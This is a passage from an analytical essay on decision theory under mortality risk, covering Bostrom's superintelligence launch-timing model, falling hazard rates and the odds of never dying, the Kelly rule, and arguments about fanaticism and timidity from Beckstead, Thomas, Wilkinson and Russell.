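A huge prize can make an agent wait if it can choose when to launch. If the only choice is to launch now or never, an endless undiscounted life justifies any risk short of certain death. But in the timing model, an agent that wants only to reach the prize should launch when the risk has fallen to *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *s*). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this threshold is 19.2%, almost the same as for a prize of 1,400 years, and an agent that starts from 50% should wait about nine years. The agent may die while waiting, but during those nine years the falling launch risk improves its chance of reaching the prize by more than the risk of dying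 first reduces it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) uses a similar trade-off. By Bostrom's account, the best time to launch in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has dropped to the background hazard rate.

The same reasoning supports the LessWrong commenter who would decline both options A and B. If an ordinary life offers even a one in a million chance of finding a way to live forever, that is 100,000 times the chance option B offers. An agent that cares only about endless life should stay alive and keep looking.

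Bostrom's figure of 97% for the largest acceptable risk assumes that nobody can reach 1,400 years without superintelligence. If people had a 20% chance of reaching that lifespan through ordinary medical research, declining the launch would give them an expected 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40 = 312 years, and the largest acceptable risk would fall to 78%. Bostrom does consider medical progress, using an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then accept a 50-year wait for a safer launch, because they would be less likely to die in that time than in ten years at present death rates.

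None of this applies when the options offer prizes of different sizes. Suppose one drug gives a 90% chance of living 1,400 years, another gives a 1% chance of living a million years, and you die immediately if the drug you take fails. The expected lifespans are 1,260 years and 10,000 years. We can't apply the rule "maximise the chance of success" until we decide which lifespan counts as success. An agent that ranks the drugs by expected lifespan should take the second, because it offers a life about 714 times as long and its chance of success is only 90 times smaller.

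At a discount rate of 3%, assuming constant hazard rates with those averages, the first drug is worth about 29 years and the second a third of a year. Without discounting, a larger prize can always make up for a smaller chance. An argument for maximizing the chance of survival therefore can't justify a gamble that greatly lowers that chance for a bigger prize, even though both are based on the enormous value of a long future.

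### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom notes that a disaster might not kill everyone, and that the risk in his formula could more generally be the expected fraction of the population that dies. Critics have focused on this. Suppose that a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and to give the other 3% an average of 1,400 years. Beforehand, everyone's expected lifespan would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Hardly anyone would accept this launch, but the formula gives it the same value as one with a 97% risk that everyone dies.

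The critics add that anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider the shared risk worse. If 3% of eight billion people survive, those 240 million can have descendants, which extinction would make impossible.

Bostrom replies that his simple formula shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. The lottery also leaves people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

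These are reasons to think the lottery is worse, but they don't make the shared risk acceptable. The more elaborate models don't avoid the problem either, since the case worked through above still ends with a launch that has an 18.6% chance of killing everybody. The objection is serious for anyone who would take the risk on behalf of others, but it doesn't apply to someone who takes a 97% risk with her own life, because nobody else dies for her benefit.

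Leaving out future people also changes how much risk is worth taking. Bostrom's agent stops safety work fairly soon because each person has a 2.5% chance of dying every year, but humanity can outlive its present members. Suppose humanity's hazard rate from all other causes is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. An agent that wants to give humanity the best chance of a very long future should wait 38 years, until the launch risk is about 0.9%. An agent that wants the best chance for a person now alive would launch after nine years, at a risk of 19%. Neither agent discounts the future, so the difference comes entirely from whose survival they want to secure. Binder similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

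Bostrom sets future people aside, and says that his focus on existing people is one component of a moral view, not his overall position. His earlier work on existential risk took the opposite starting point. Philosophers often work out what a single moral theory implies, but considering only existing people determines much of the result here, which is a good reason to mention that restriction when quoting the 97%.

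Many existing people also want their children to outlive them or humanity to continue after their deaths. Bostrom thinks concern for family might roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of his grandparents. But this covers only concern for people who are already alive. The wish for humanity to continue is not offset in this way, and it counts against every gamble that could end in extinction.

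In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would want anything like the trade Bostrom describes. He expects most people would call it crazy to accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, though he cites no survey. Among the readers who answered Caplan's question about their own lives, one was reluctant to accept more than a 5% chance of instant death, and another would have accepted 95%. The group was too small and self-selected to show what most people want, but its answers suggest that no single level of risk would suit everyone.

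Häggström therefore wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom states that his analysis implies no particular policy, but he also sums up his findings as practical advice to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing if it can improve human health, even with some chance that it kills the species. The calculation alone doesn't establish this, because most people might refuse a gamble even if it raises everyone's life expectancy.

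## Yearly risk, expected lifespan and the chance of never ending

Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years come from constant yearly risks of death. If the risk stays constant, nobody lives forever, however low it is, so his model leaves out the outcome that makes option B attractive. A person or a civilisation has a chance of never ending only if the yearly risk falls fast enough over time.

### Expected lifespan as a sum of survival chances

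The survival function S(*t*) is the probability of still being alive after *t* years. It starts at 1 and never rises. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the hazards in successive years, the chance of completing *n* years is the chance of getting through each of them in turn:

S(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ)

Expected lifespan, counted in completed years, is the sum S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + … Each year adds one to the total if the person completes it and nothing if she doesn't, so on average it adds the probability that she completes it. For example, if half of a group live exactly one year, 30% live two and 20% live three, the ordinary average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 years. Everyone completes the first year, half complete the second and a fifth complete the third, so the sum is also 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. If people can die at any moment, the sum becomes the area under the curve S(*t*).

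With a constant hazard of 1% a year, S(*t*) is e^(−0.01*t*) and the area under it is 100 years. Half the people facing this hazard die within 69 years, and about one in 22,000 reaches 1,000 years. The chance of surviving forever is the limit of S(*t*) as *t* grows, which is zero.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that only a constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that future risk doesn't depend on how long someone has survived. At a constant risk of 1% a year, someone who has survived 10,000 years can still expect to live only another 100 on average.

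### When the hazards have a finite sum

Something with some chance of ending each year may never end, even in infinite time, if that chance keeps falling. If the chance stays above some fixed level, it must end eventually. Provided that no single year brings a certain end, the chance of never ending is positive exactly when the hazards over all time have a finite sum.

The first half of the proof covers hazards whose sum grows without limit. For any hazard *h*, 1 − *h* is at most e^(−*h*), so S(*n*) is at most e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)). This bound shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the chance of survival does too.

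If the sum is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than a half. The chance of dying in any of those years cannot exceed the sum of their hazards, so a person who gets that far has a better than even chance of never dying. Her chance of getting that far is the product of a finite number of yearly survival chances, each above zero, so it is above zero too. Multiplying the two gives a positive chance of surviving forever.

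If the hazard changes smoothly, the chance of never ending is exactly e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over all time. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every century, *H* is 0.01 × 100/ln 2, or about 1.44, and the chance of never ending is e^(−1.44), or about 24%. (If the hazard stayed level during each century and halved only at the end of it, *H* would be 2 and the chance about 14%.) Nearly all of the danger comes early. A person facing the smoothly falling hazard has a 49% chance of surviving the first century and a 25% chance of surviving five centuries. If she survives five, she has a 96% chance of never dying.

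The speed of the decline matters as much as the starting level. If the hazard took two centuries to halve, the chance of never ending would fall from 24% to less than 6%. A starting hazard of 2% would have the same effect.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures the total danger of an endless future in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting hazard that would be equally dangerous. For a 1% yearly hazard that halves every century, this is about 144 years. So an endless life with a falling hazard can be less dangerous than 150 years at a constant 1%.

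### An infinite expectation for someone certain to die

Any chance of living forever makes expected lifespan infinite, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the hazard after *t* years is *a*/(1 + *t*), for some positive number *a*. It falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total up to year *t* is *a* × ln(1 + *t*), which grows without limit. The chance of still being alive is therefore

S(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*)ᵃ

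and it shrinks to zero for every positive *a*. Death is certain. The area under the curve is 1/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1, but infinite if *a* is 1 or less. Schultheis and his co-authors needed this result for a practical reason: a learning program that adds up future rewards with these weights gets a finite total only if *a* is above 1.

When *a* is exactly 1, the expected lifespan is infinite, but it accumulates very slowly over time. The first 1,000 years contribute 6.9 years, the first million contribute 13.8, and the first 10¹⁰⁰ contribute 230. Someone who knew that the universe would end after 10¹⁰⁰ years would therefore have an expected lifespan of 230 years instead of an infinite one.

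The hazards in the table below all start at 1% a year. The middle two rows use the same formula as before, stretched over a longer period.

| Hazard after *t* years | Chance of reaching 1,000 years | Chance of reaching a million years | Expected lifespan | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 0.005% | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴³ | 100 years | 0 |
| 2/(200 + *t*) | 2.8% | 1 in 25 million | 200 years | 0 |
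| 1/(100 + *t*) | 9.1% | 1 in 10,000 | infinite | 0 |
| 1%, halving every century | 23.7% | 23.6% | infinite | 23.6% |

An agent that ranks prospects by expected lifespan alone is indifferent between the last two rows, even though only the last row offers any chance of never dying, and that chance is almost one in four. The last row also offers a better chance of reaching any particular date far in the future. Over the next few decades, the four rows differ little.

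### When the hazard itself is unknown

Nobody knows the true hazard far into the future, and this uncertainty can lengthen expected lifespan enormously. Suppose that an agent is 99% confident that the hazard is 1% a year and gives 1% credence to its being one in a million, and that whichever it is, it never changes. The expected lifespan is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years

About 99% of this comes from the possibility the agent considers unlikely. The agent is still more likely than not to die within 71 years and has only about a 1% chance of reaching 1,000.

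Averaging the hazards first gives 0.99% a year, and someone certain of that figure would expect to live 101 years. This is a hundredth of the correct answer, because averaging treats the agent as facing a medium-sized danger forever, when it faces either a large one or a tiny one.

Survival is also evidence about which hazard is the true one. If the agent is still alive after 460 years, the two possibilities are about equally likely. After 1,000 years, the agent should be 99.5% confident that the hazard is the low one, and should estimate its chance of dying in the following year at less than 0.005%. That is less than a two-hundredth of its original estimate, even though the true hazard never changed.

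Economists know this pattern from Weitzman (1998), *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which considers how to value a benefit centuries from now when nobody knows what the discount rate will be. Weitzman averages the discount factors, meaning the present worth of a future dollar in each scenario, rather than the rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a dollar in 100 years is worth about 37 cents today at 1% and 0.7 cents at 5%. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a steady rate of 1.7%, well below the average rate of 3%. Over 500 years, the equivalent rate is 1.1%.

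Weitzman proves that the discount rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as the time horizon lengthens. His proof weights each scenario by its probability times its discount factor. The weight of a 5% scenario relative to a 1% scenario shrinks by about 4% a year, so it approaches zero however probable the 5% scenario was initially. If hazard rates replace his discount rates, his weights become the probabilities that a surviving agent should give to each possible hazard rate.

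His result was controversial in its original setting. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that if the planner instead calculates an investment's expected value at the future date, the effective rate rises over time towards the highest possible one. Most economists who joined the debate came to accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they still disagree about the reasons for it. This dispute doesn't arise for survival, because if an agent doesn't know which hazard it faces, its probability of being alive in 500 years is the average of the survival probabilities under each hazard.

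An agent may spread its credence over a range of hazards. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) uses this idea to explain why people in experiments discount short delays more steeply than long ones, as if the risk of losing a reward fell with the delay. A constant but unknown risk produces that pattern. For one family of such distributions, Schultheis and colleagues give the expected hazard after *t* years as α/(β + *t*), where α and β describe the agent's initial beliefs.

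These are the hazards in the middle rows of the table. With α = 1 and β = 100, an agent expects a hazard of 1% on average and considers lower hazards more probable than higher ones, all the way down to zero. Its expected lifespan is infinite, even though the agent is certain that the hazard is constant and that it will therefore die. The possibility that the hazard lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 adds about 230 years to the expected lifespan, and so does each tenfold range below that.

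With α = 2 and β = 200, the average hazard is still 1%, but the agent considers hazards very close to zero much less likely, and its expected lifespan is only 200 years. The difference between 200 years and infinity therefore comes entirely from the agent's credence in hazards too small for any experience to distinguish from zero. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* contains a similar result about pure time preference. If the right rate is uncertain and might be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected discounted harm from climate change can approach infinity.

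This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust very large expected lifespans. In the two-hazard example, cutting the credence in the low hazard from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected lifespan from 10,099 years to 1,100, and few people could say which credence is right. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to set the chance of surviving forever at exactly zero. If an agent gives 1% credence to a yearly hazard that starts at 1% and halves every century, and 99% to a constant hazard, its chance of surviving forever is 0.24%. That chance is zero only if the agent is completely certain that the yearly hazards add up to infinity.

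### Making the hazard fall

Eubanks's simplest way to keep a hazard falling is to make copies. Suppose some data sits on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. A single drive has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten years. But suppose the owner adds one drive a year, keeps them all in separate places, and replaces any that fail, copying the data from a working drive. The data disappears only if every drive fails in the same year. The chance of that is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. These hazards add up to 1, so the data has a positive chance of lasting forever, which Eubanks calculates as 28.9%.

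Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that even logarithmic growth in the number of copies is enough to give a chance of lasting forever. If each copy has a 50% yearly risk, any logarithm with a base below 2 works. Base 2 itself fails, because keeping log₂(*t*) copies in year *t* makes the chance of losing them all that year about 1/*t*, and those chances have an infinite sum. After a million years, base 2 gives about 20 copies and base 1.9 gives about 22. If the risk to each copy is already falling as 1/*t*, a single backup is enough, because the chance of losing both in the same year falls as 1/*t*², and those chances have a finite sum.

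All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Eubanks notes that a constant chance of losing everything at once, such as from a comet, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero however many copies there are. The expected lifespan can still be long. If the shared risk is one in a million a year, the expected lifespan of the data on the growing set of drives is about 289,000 years, compared with about one year for a single drive.

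Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice. For example, the system that detects and replaces lost copies may fail, so it needs backups too. If the copies' fates are only partly linked, adding more copies can compensate for the link. But the speed of light limits how fast copies can spread, and the universe may eventually be unable to sustain any of them.

Copying helps a subject survive only if a copy's survival counts as its own. Eubanks says this is true of data but not of an original oil painting. For a civilisation, it seems natural to count a colony on another planet. It is much less clear that a copy of a person should count, and someone who doesn't think a copy would be her gets nothing from this strategy.

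Anything that cannot copy itself has to lower its hazard by getting better and better at predicting and avoiding danger. Eubanks thinks this is possible but harder, partly because such a system may have to rewrite itself to cope with new threats. He compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and similarly, none can tell whether an arbitrary self-modifying system will one day drop its rule against destroying itself.

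Eubanks suggests that every such system therefore faces an unknowable extra chance of self-destruction, equal to the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. This doesn't follow, because a carefully designed system is not a randomly chosen program, and Eubanks himself points out that engineers can prove that particular programs behave as intended.

### Gambling with a life again and again

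A falling hazard improves every measure of survival, but choosing between gambles means trading one measure for another. The drug with a 1% chance of a million years, for instance, offered a longer expected lifespan than the one with a 90% chance of 1,400 years, but a far smaller chance of surviving at all.

The conflict gets worse when gambles are repeated. Suppose a person with 40 years left can triple her remaining life at a 50% risk of immediate death, and can repeat the gamble as often as she likes. Each round multiplies her expected remaining life by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

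| Rounds | Chance of being alive | Remaining years if alive | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,080 | 135 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.4 million | 2,300 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 139 billion | 133,000 |

After 20 rounds, her expected lifespan has risen about 3,300-fold, and her chance of being alive is about one in a million. If she values every year equally, she should still want a 21st round, and then a 22nd. There is no best plan, because stopping later always gives her a higher expected lifespan than stopping sooner. But if she chooses the option that looks better at every round, she never stops and is certain to die, which is the worst result of all.

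Other aims do give her a place to stop. If she wants to be alive in 1,000 years, she should gamble exactly three times, because that is the smallest number of gambles that gets her there. If she mainly wants to live out the next 40 years, she shouldn't gamble at all. At a discount rate of 3%, she would also refuse the first round.

A LessWrong contributor proposed a card game with the same structure. In an infinite deck, half the cards double your utility for the rest of your life, a tenth kill you, and the rest do nothing. Each draw multiplies expected utility by 1.4, so an agent that maximises expected utility keeps drawing until it dies. Twenty draws raise expected utility more than 800-fold but leave a 12% chance of being alive. The contributor took this to suggest that maximising expected utility may be the wrong rule.

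The same contributor argued that rational societies will eventually exterminate all life. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb reportedly put the chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere at three in a million, and they tested it anyway. If somebody took a similar risk once a century to win a conflict, life would last about another 33 million years on average. The contributor estimated that life would last only about 2,000 years if the pace of events also doubled every century. Each decision could still be sensible for the people making it, because three in a million is a tiny risk compared with that of losing a war.

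But this assumes that the people who decide care mainly about their own lives. For an agent that counts all future years equally, a three in a million chance of losing 33 million years is an expected loss of about 100 years, and few advantages in a war are worth that much. If people could stop taking these risks for good, the future at stake would be longer and the expected loss even larger. The argument shows how selfish or impatient agents could bring about extinction through a series of choices that are each reasonable by their own standards, but not that agents who value a long future would do so.

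The tripling gamble is more troubling for patient agents because its prize grows with the stake. After ten successful rounds, the person is risking 2.4 million years, but another win would bring her 4.7 million more. Valuing the future highly makes her unwilling to risk it for a small benefit, but doesn't stop her from risking it for a much longer future.

### What the Kelly rule maximises

A reader of the extermination argument objected that an agent can almost always stake less than everything, and should do so to avoid ruin. The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, is a precise version of this advice for gamblers. Under the rule, a bettor stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth after the bet, which is the same as maximising its long-run growth rate.

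Suppose she can bet repeatedly on a fair coin, tripling her stake if she wins and losing it if she loses. Betting everything each time maximizes her expected wealth. After 20 rounds, her expected wealth is 3,300 times what she started with, but she is almost certainly penniless. Under the Kelly rule, she bets a quarter of her wealth each time. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, so ten wins and ten losses leave her with about 3.2 times what she started with. Her expected wealth grows only 10.5-fold over the 20 rounds, but she never goes broke.

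| | Bet everything | Bet a quarter (Kelly) |
|---|---|---|
| What it maximises | expected wealth | long-run growth rate |
| Expected wealth after 20 rounds | 3,300 times the start | 10.5 times the start |
| Wealth after ten wins and ten losses | nothing | 3.2 times the start |
| Chance of having any money left | 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% |

However, a person usually can't stake a quarter of her life. Applied to years of life, the rule amounts to logarithmic utility, which allows no risk of instant death. It would exclude the tripling gamble even at a risk of one in a billion, as well as surgery for the patient with three weeks to live. Although the rule is excellent for managing money, it is far too cautious for decisions about survival, at least for anyone who could lose everything at once.

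A high growth rate also doesn't guarantee the best chance of survival. Biologists have long used the geometric mean of a population's growth rates as a guide to whether the population will last. This is the counterpart of what the Kelly rule maximises. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) tested the guide in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* by simulating populations of 100 individuals that had good and bad years at random. In some settings, the average population size grew exponentially while almost every population died out, because a few lucky populations became so large that they dominated the average. Similarly, if a person keeps gambling to triple her lifespan, her expected lifespan can keep growing even as she becomes almost certain to lose one of the gambles and die.

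The geometric mean was a better guide to survival than the simple average in some of the simulations, but it was sometimes wrong. Okabe and colleagues compared a population whose growth rate stayed close to 0.8 with one whose rate varied between 0.6 and 1.0. The steady population had the higher geometric mean and was more likely to survive for the first 30 generations. After 40 generations, the variable population was more likely to have survived, but the difference was by then extremely small.

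The reversal occurs because both populations were shrinking. When steady behaviour leads to certain extinction, only an unusual run of good years can keep a population going, and variable growth makes such a run more likely. The patient with three weeks to live is in much the same situation. If she wants to be alive next year, she should have the operation even if it will probably kill her.

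## Why a tiny chance of a vast lifespan can dominate expected value

Someone who keeps gambling to triple her remaining life gives up her chance of survival over many rounds. If her utility function has no upper limit, a single offer can persuade her to give up almost all of it at once. Let immediate death be worth zero, and let u(*x*) be the utility of some certain lifespan *x*. Pick any probability *p* above zero, however small. Since her utility has no upper limit, some longer lifespan *y* is worth more than u(*x*)/*p*. Multiplying by *p* gives

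*p* × u(*y*) > u(*x*)

so the gamble has a higher expected utility than the certain lifespan. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the reverse also holds: an agent that ranks prospects by expected value and is fanatical must place no limit on value.

In this proof, we fix the probability first and then choose the lifespan. If every year counts equally, a one in a trillion chance of a long life has a higher expected value than 100 certain years once that life exceeds 10¹⁴ years. If the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the life must exceed 10¹⁰⁰² years. The required lifespan is finite for any nonzero probability, but it grows without limit as the probability shrinks.

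The proof doesn't require every year to count equally. It also holds for logarithmic utility, because that has no upper limit either, though the lifespan needed is far longer.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Most people would refuse such a gamble if it were offered in one step, but Beckstead and Thomas reach it gradually. In their story, a dying person starts with a ticket for one more year of happy life. Each trade she makes with the devil multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999.

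| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The person makes all 50,000 trades with the devil within an hour and dies that night. Her last ticket looks much worse than her first, even though every trade looked like a bargain.

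If she values years equally, each trade multiplies her expected lifespan by 9.99, so she should accept them all. With logarithmic utility she would stop after 999 trades, with a 37% chance of 10⁹⁹⁹ years, because another factor of ten would then raise her utility by only a thousandth, too little to make up for the lost probability. But if the devil instead squares the number of years each time, starting from the ten-year ticket, her expected utility roughly doubles with every trade and she has no reason to stop.

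### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* uses much steeper increases. You start with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and otherwise you die within an hour. For one penny, a salesman will cut your chance by a millionth of itself, to 79.99992%, and raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years. You won't run out of memory or other resources in that time. The next trade is free and again swaps a chance of living *N* years for a very slightly smaller chance of living 10ᴺ years.

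The first trade raises the logarithm of the lifespan from ten billion to 10^(10^10), so an agent with logarithmic utility should gladly accept it. After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the lifespan if the agent survives is a tower of powers, 10^(10^(10^…)), containing about 2.3 billion tens.

Some unbounded utility functions grow so slowly that an agent with one would eventually refuse these offers. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of tens in the tower. Each trade then adds only one to its utility, and the agent stops after about a million trades, with a 29% chance of survival. The salesman can tempt this agent too, with a second set of offers that starts from an 80% chance of a lifespan written as a tower of ten tens. The next lifespan is a tower with as many tens as the previous lifespan had years, and accepting it lowers the chance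 of survival by only one part in ten billion. However slowly an unbounded utility function grows, some sequence of lifespans grows fast enough that the agent will keep trading until it has almost no chance of survival.

Yudkowsky credits the argument to Wei Dai, who used it against unbounded utility functions. Dai pointed out that someone with such a function would swap an 80% chance of a long life for an almost unimaginably small chance of some longer one. Yudkowsky split the swap into a series of small trades, which makes it harder to reject. If improvements add up, anyone who thinks the last gamble is worse than the first must find at least one trade that was not an improvement.

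If an agent has a bounded utility function, we can find the first trade it refuses. Suppose it values a life of *y* years at *y*/(*y* + 100), which has a ceiling of 1. The agent accepts the devil's first five trades, which give it a 99.5% chance of living 100,000 years and an expected utility of 0.994016. The sixth trade would lower the chance to about 99.4%. At that probability, even a lifespan worth the full 1 would have an expected utility of only 0.994015, so the agent refuses no matter how many years the devil offers.

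### Fanaticism, timidity or non-transitivity

It is timid to refuse a fall of a tenth of a percentage point in probability no matter how long a lifespan is offered in return. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who avoids both timidity and fanaticism has to give up transitivity.

Suppose that timidity is false. Then there is some small proportional fall in probability, say a thousandth, that a long enough life can always make up for. Some ticket with a 0.999 chance of a longer life is therefore better than a guaranteed lifespan, some ticket with a 0.999² chance of a still longer life is better than that, and so on. After about 25,000 trades, the chance is down to one in 100 billion. If betterness is transitive, this last ticket is better than the guaranteed lifespan. The same steps work for any guaranteed lifespan and any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

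The proof works even if what counts as a small fall in probability depends on where one starts. A critic could suggest that the falls would then shrink as they near some threshold and never get past it. But any reasonable standard of closeness treats probabilities just above and just below a threshold as close to it, so one step can reach the threshold and the next can cross it.

Giving up transitivity can cost a person money. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, the buyer pays a penny to start trading. When she regrets the result, the salesman offers her the original gamble for another penny, and she accepts. She now has what she started with and is two cents poorer. If her preferences stay the same, he can repeat these trades as often as he likes.

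She could protect herself by looking ahead and refusing to start, but that wouldn't help if the devil laid all his tickets on a table and told her to choose one. If each ticket is better than the one before it, and the first is better than the last, then whichever she picks, another ticket is better. She could avoid this circle by saying that the first and last tickets are incomparable, but then she could no longer call the last ticket worse than the first.

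The philosopher Larry Temkin has defended non-transitivity at length, and Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the subject to him. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that Temkin's most compelling arguments assume there is more than one kind of value. The devil's deals involve only one kind, happy years, so those arguments are of little help to the dying person.

### Multiplying the stakes

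Wilkinson is mainly concerned with moral choices. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people who accept long shots like this accept them because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson argues that rejecting them has bad consequences even for people who reject expected value theory.

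Wilkinson's continuum argument resembles the devil's trades. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain, and saving 10^(10^10) with probability 0.999999² seems better still. The series continues until the chance is as small as you like. The argument assumes transitivity and that a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly smaller chance. Wilkinson admits that an opponent may find it easier to drop this second assumption than to accept fanaticism.

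Wilkinson has a further argument against opponents who think that saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one in a million chance of saving any number, however large. Such an opponent might still think that a one in a million chance of saving ten billion people is better than saving one person for certain. But if we multiply the number of people in both options by 1,000, she has to say that saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one in a million chance of saving ten trillion. Her ranking has changed even though the probabilities and the ratio between the prizes are the same, which violates a principle Wilkinson calls scale independence.

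She could keep the principle by saying that no prize at one in a million beats a certain benefit, even one as small as an extra hour of life. But we can go from certainty down to one in a million in steps as small as we like. If a big enough prize could make each step down better for her, transitivity would imply that some prize at one in a million beats the certain benefit. So there must be a step for which no prize is big enough. Because scale makes no difference to her, this must be true however small the benefit at the higher probability is. An hour of life at that probability is then no worse than 10^(10^10) lives at the next one down, even if the two probabilities differ by less than a trillionth.

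Giving up scale independence is the more attractive option, at least for the length of a single life. An agent with the utility function *y*/(*y* + 100) prefers a 50% chance of 100 years to ten certain years, but prefers 1,000 certain years to a 50% chance of 10,000. That seems reasonable if later centuries add less to a life than earlier ones. Wilkinson accepts that the hundredth apple can be worth less than the first. His principle applies to units of value, and he assumes that each additional life adds as much value as any other. The argument is therefore much stronger for numbers of people than for years in one person's life.

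### Lives that the choice cannot affect

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity makes our choices depend on distant events we can't influence. Suppose that *n* people will exist in another galaxy with probability *p*, whatever we do. We can create either *n* lives here with a tiny probability *q*, or a much larger number, *N*, with probability *p*.

| | Chance *p* | Chance *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
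| Distant lives, whatever we do | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller project here | 0 | *n* | 0 |
| Larger project here | *N* | 0 | 0 |
| All lives with the smaller project | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| All lives with the larger project | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

Let *N* be a trillion times *n*, and let *q* be less than a trillionth of *p*. The larger project offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, so it is obviously better. But in terms of total lives, the choice is between *n* lives with probability *p* + *q* and *n* + *N* lives with the slightly smaller probability *p*. An agent that is timid about lives must sometimes refuse a trade like this, so for some numbers it will not rank the larger project higher, only because certain people might exist in a galaxy it can't reach.

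Wilkinson finds a similar problem in a more familiar case. It seems that adding the same fixed amount of value to every possible result shouldn't change how two options rank. Otherwise we would need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today. But uncertainty about Egypt can still affect how someone who accepts this principle ranks her options.

Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a one in a thousand chance of saving a vast number, and she doesn't think the gamble is better. She is also unsure how good or bad ancient history was. Her best guess could be off by thousands of lives' worth of value in either direction, and extreme values are fairly likely (modelled here as a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1,000 lives). Saving one life raises the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level by at most 0.032 percentage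 points. For a level in the middle of the range, the gamble raises that chance by 0.05 points, because the total would otherwise fall short half the time, and the gamble has a one in a thousand chance of making up the difference. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also does better at every other level.

Under the principle of stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Few decision theorists reject this principle, and it requires her to prefer the gamble, but only because she is unsure about the distant past.

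Wilkinson then supposes that research could remove this uncertainty, and switches the example to the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. Whatever the person choosing discovered, she would be adding a known amount to both options, and she would go back to thinking the gamble was no better. So she knows in advance that years of digging would make her stop preferring the gamble, but she must prefer it until she has done the digging. Wilkinson finds this result more absurd than fanaticism, and calls the argument the Indology objection.

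### Russell's criticisms

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principles behind these arguments count against fanaticism too. The argument about distant galaxies appeals to separability, the idea that we can ignore whatever is the same under both options. Russell tests it with three lotteries. Toss a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two happy lives if this happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer each time, so W is better than either. If separability is true, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. Russell then uses a bonus coin to decide how X and Y line up:

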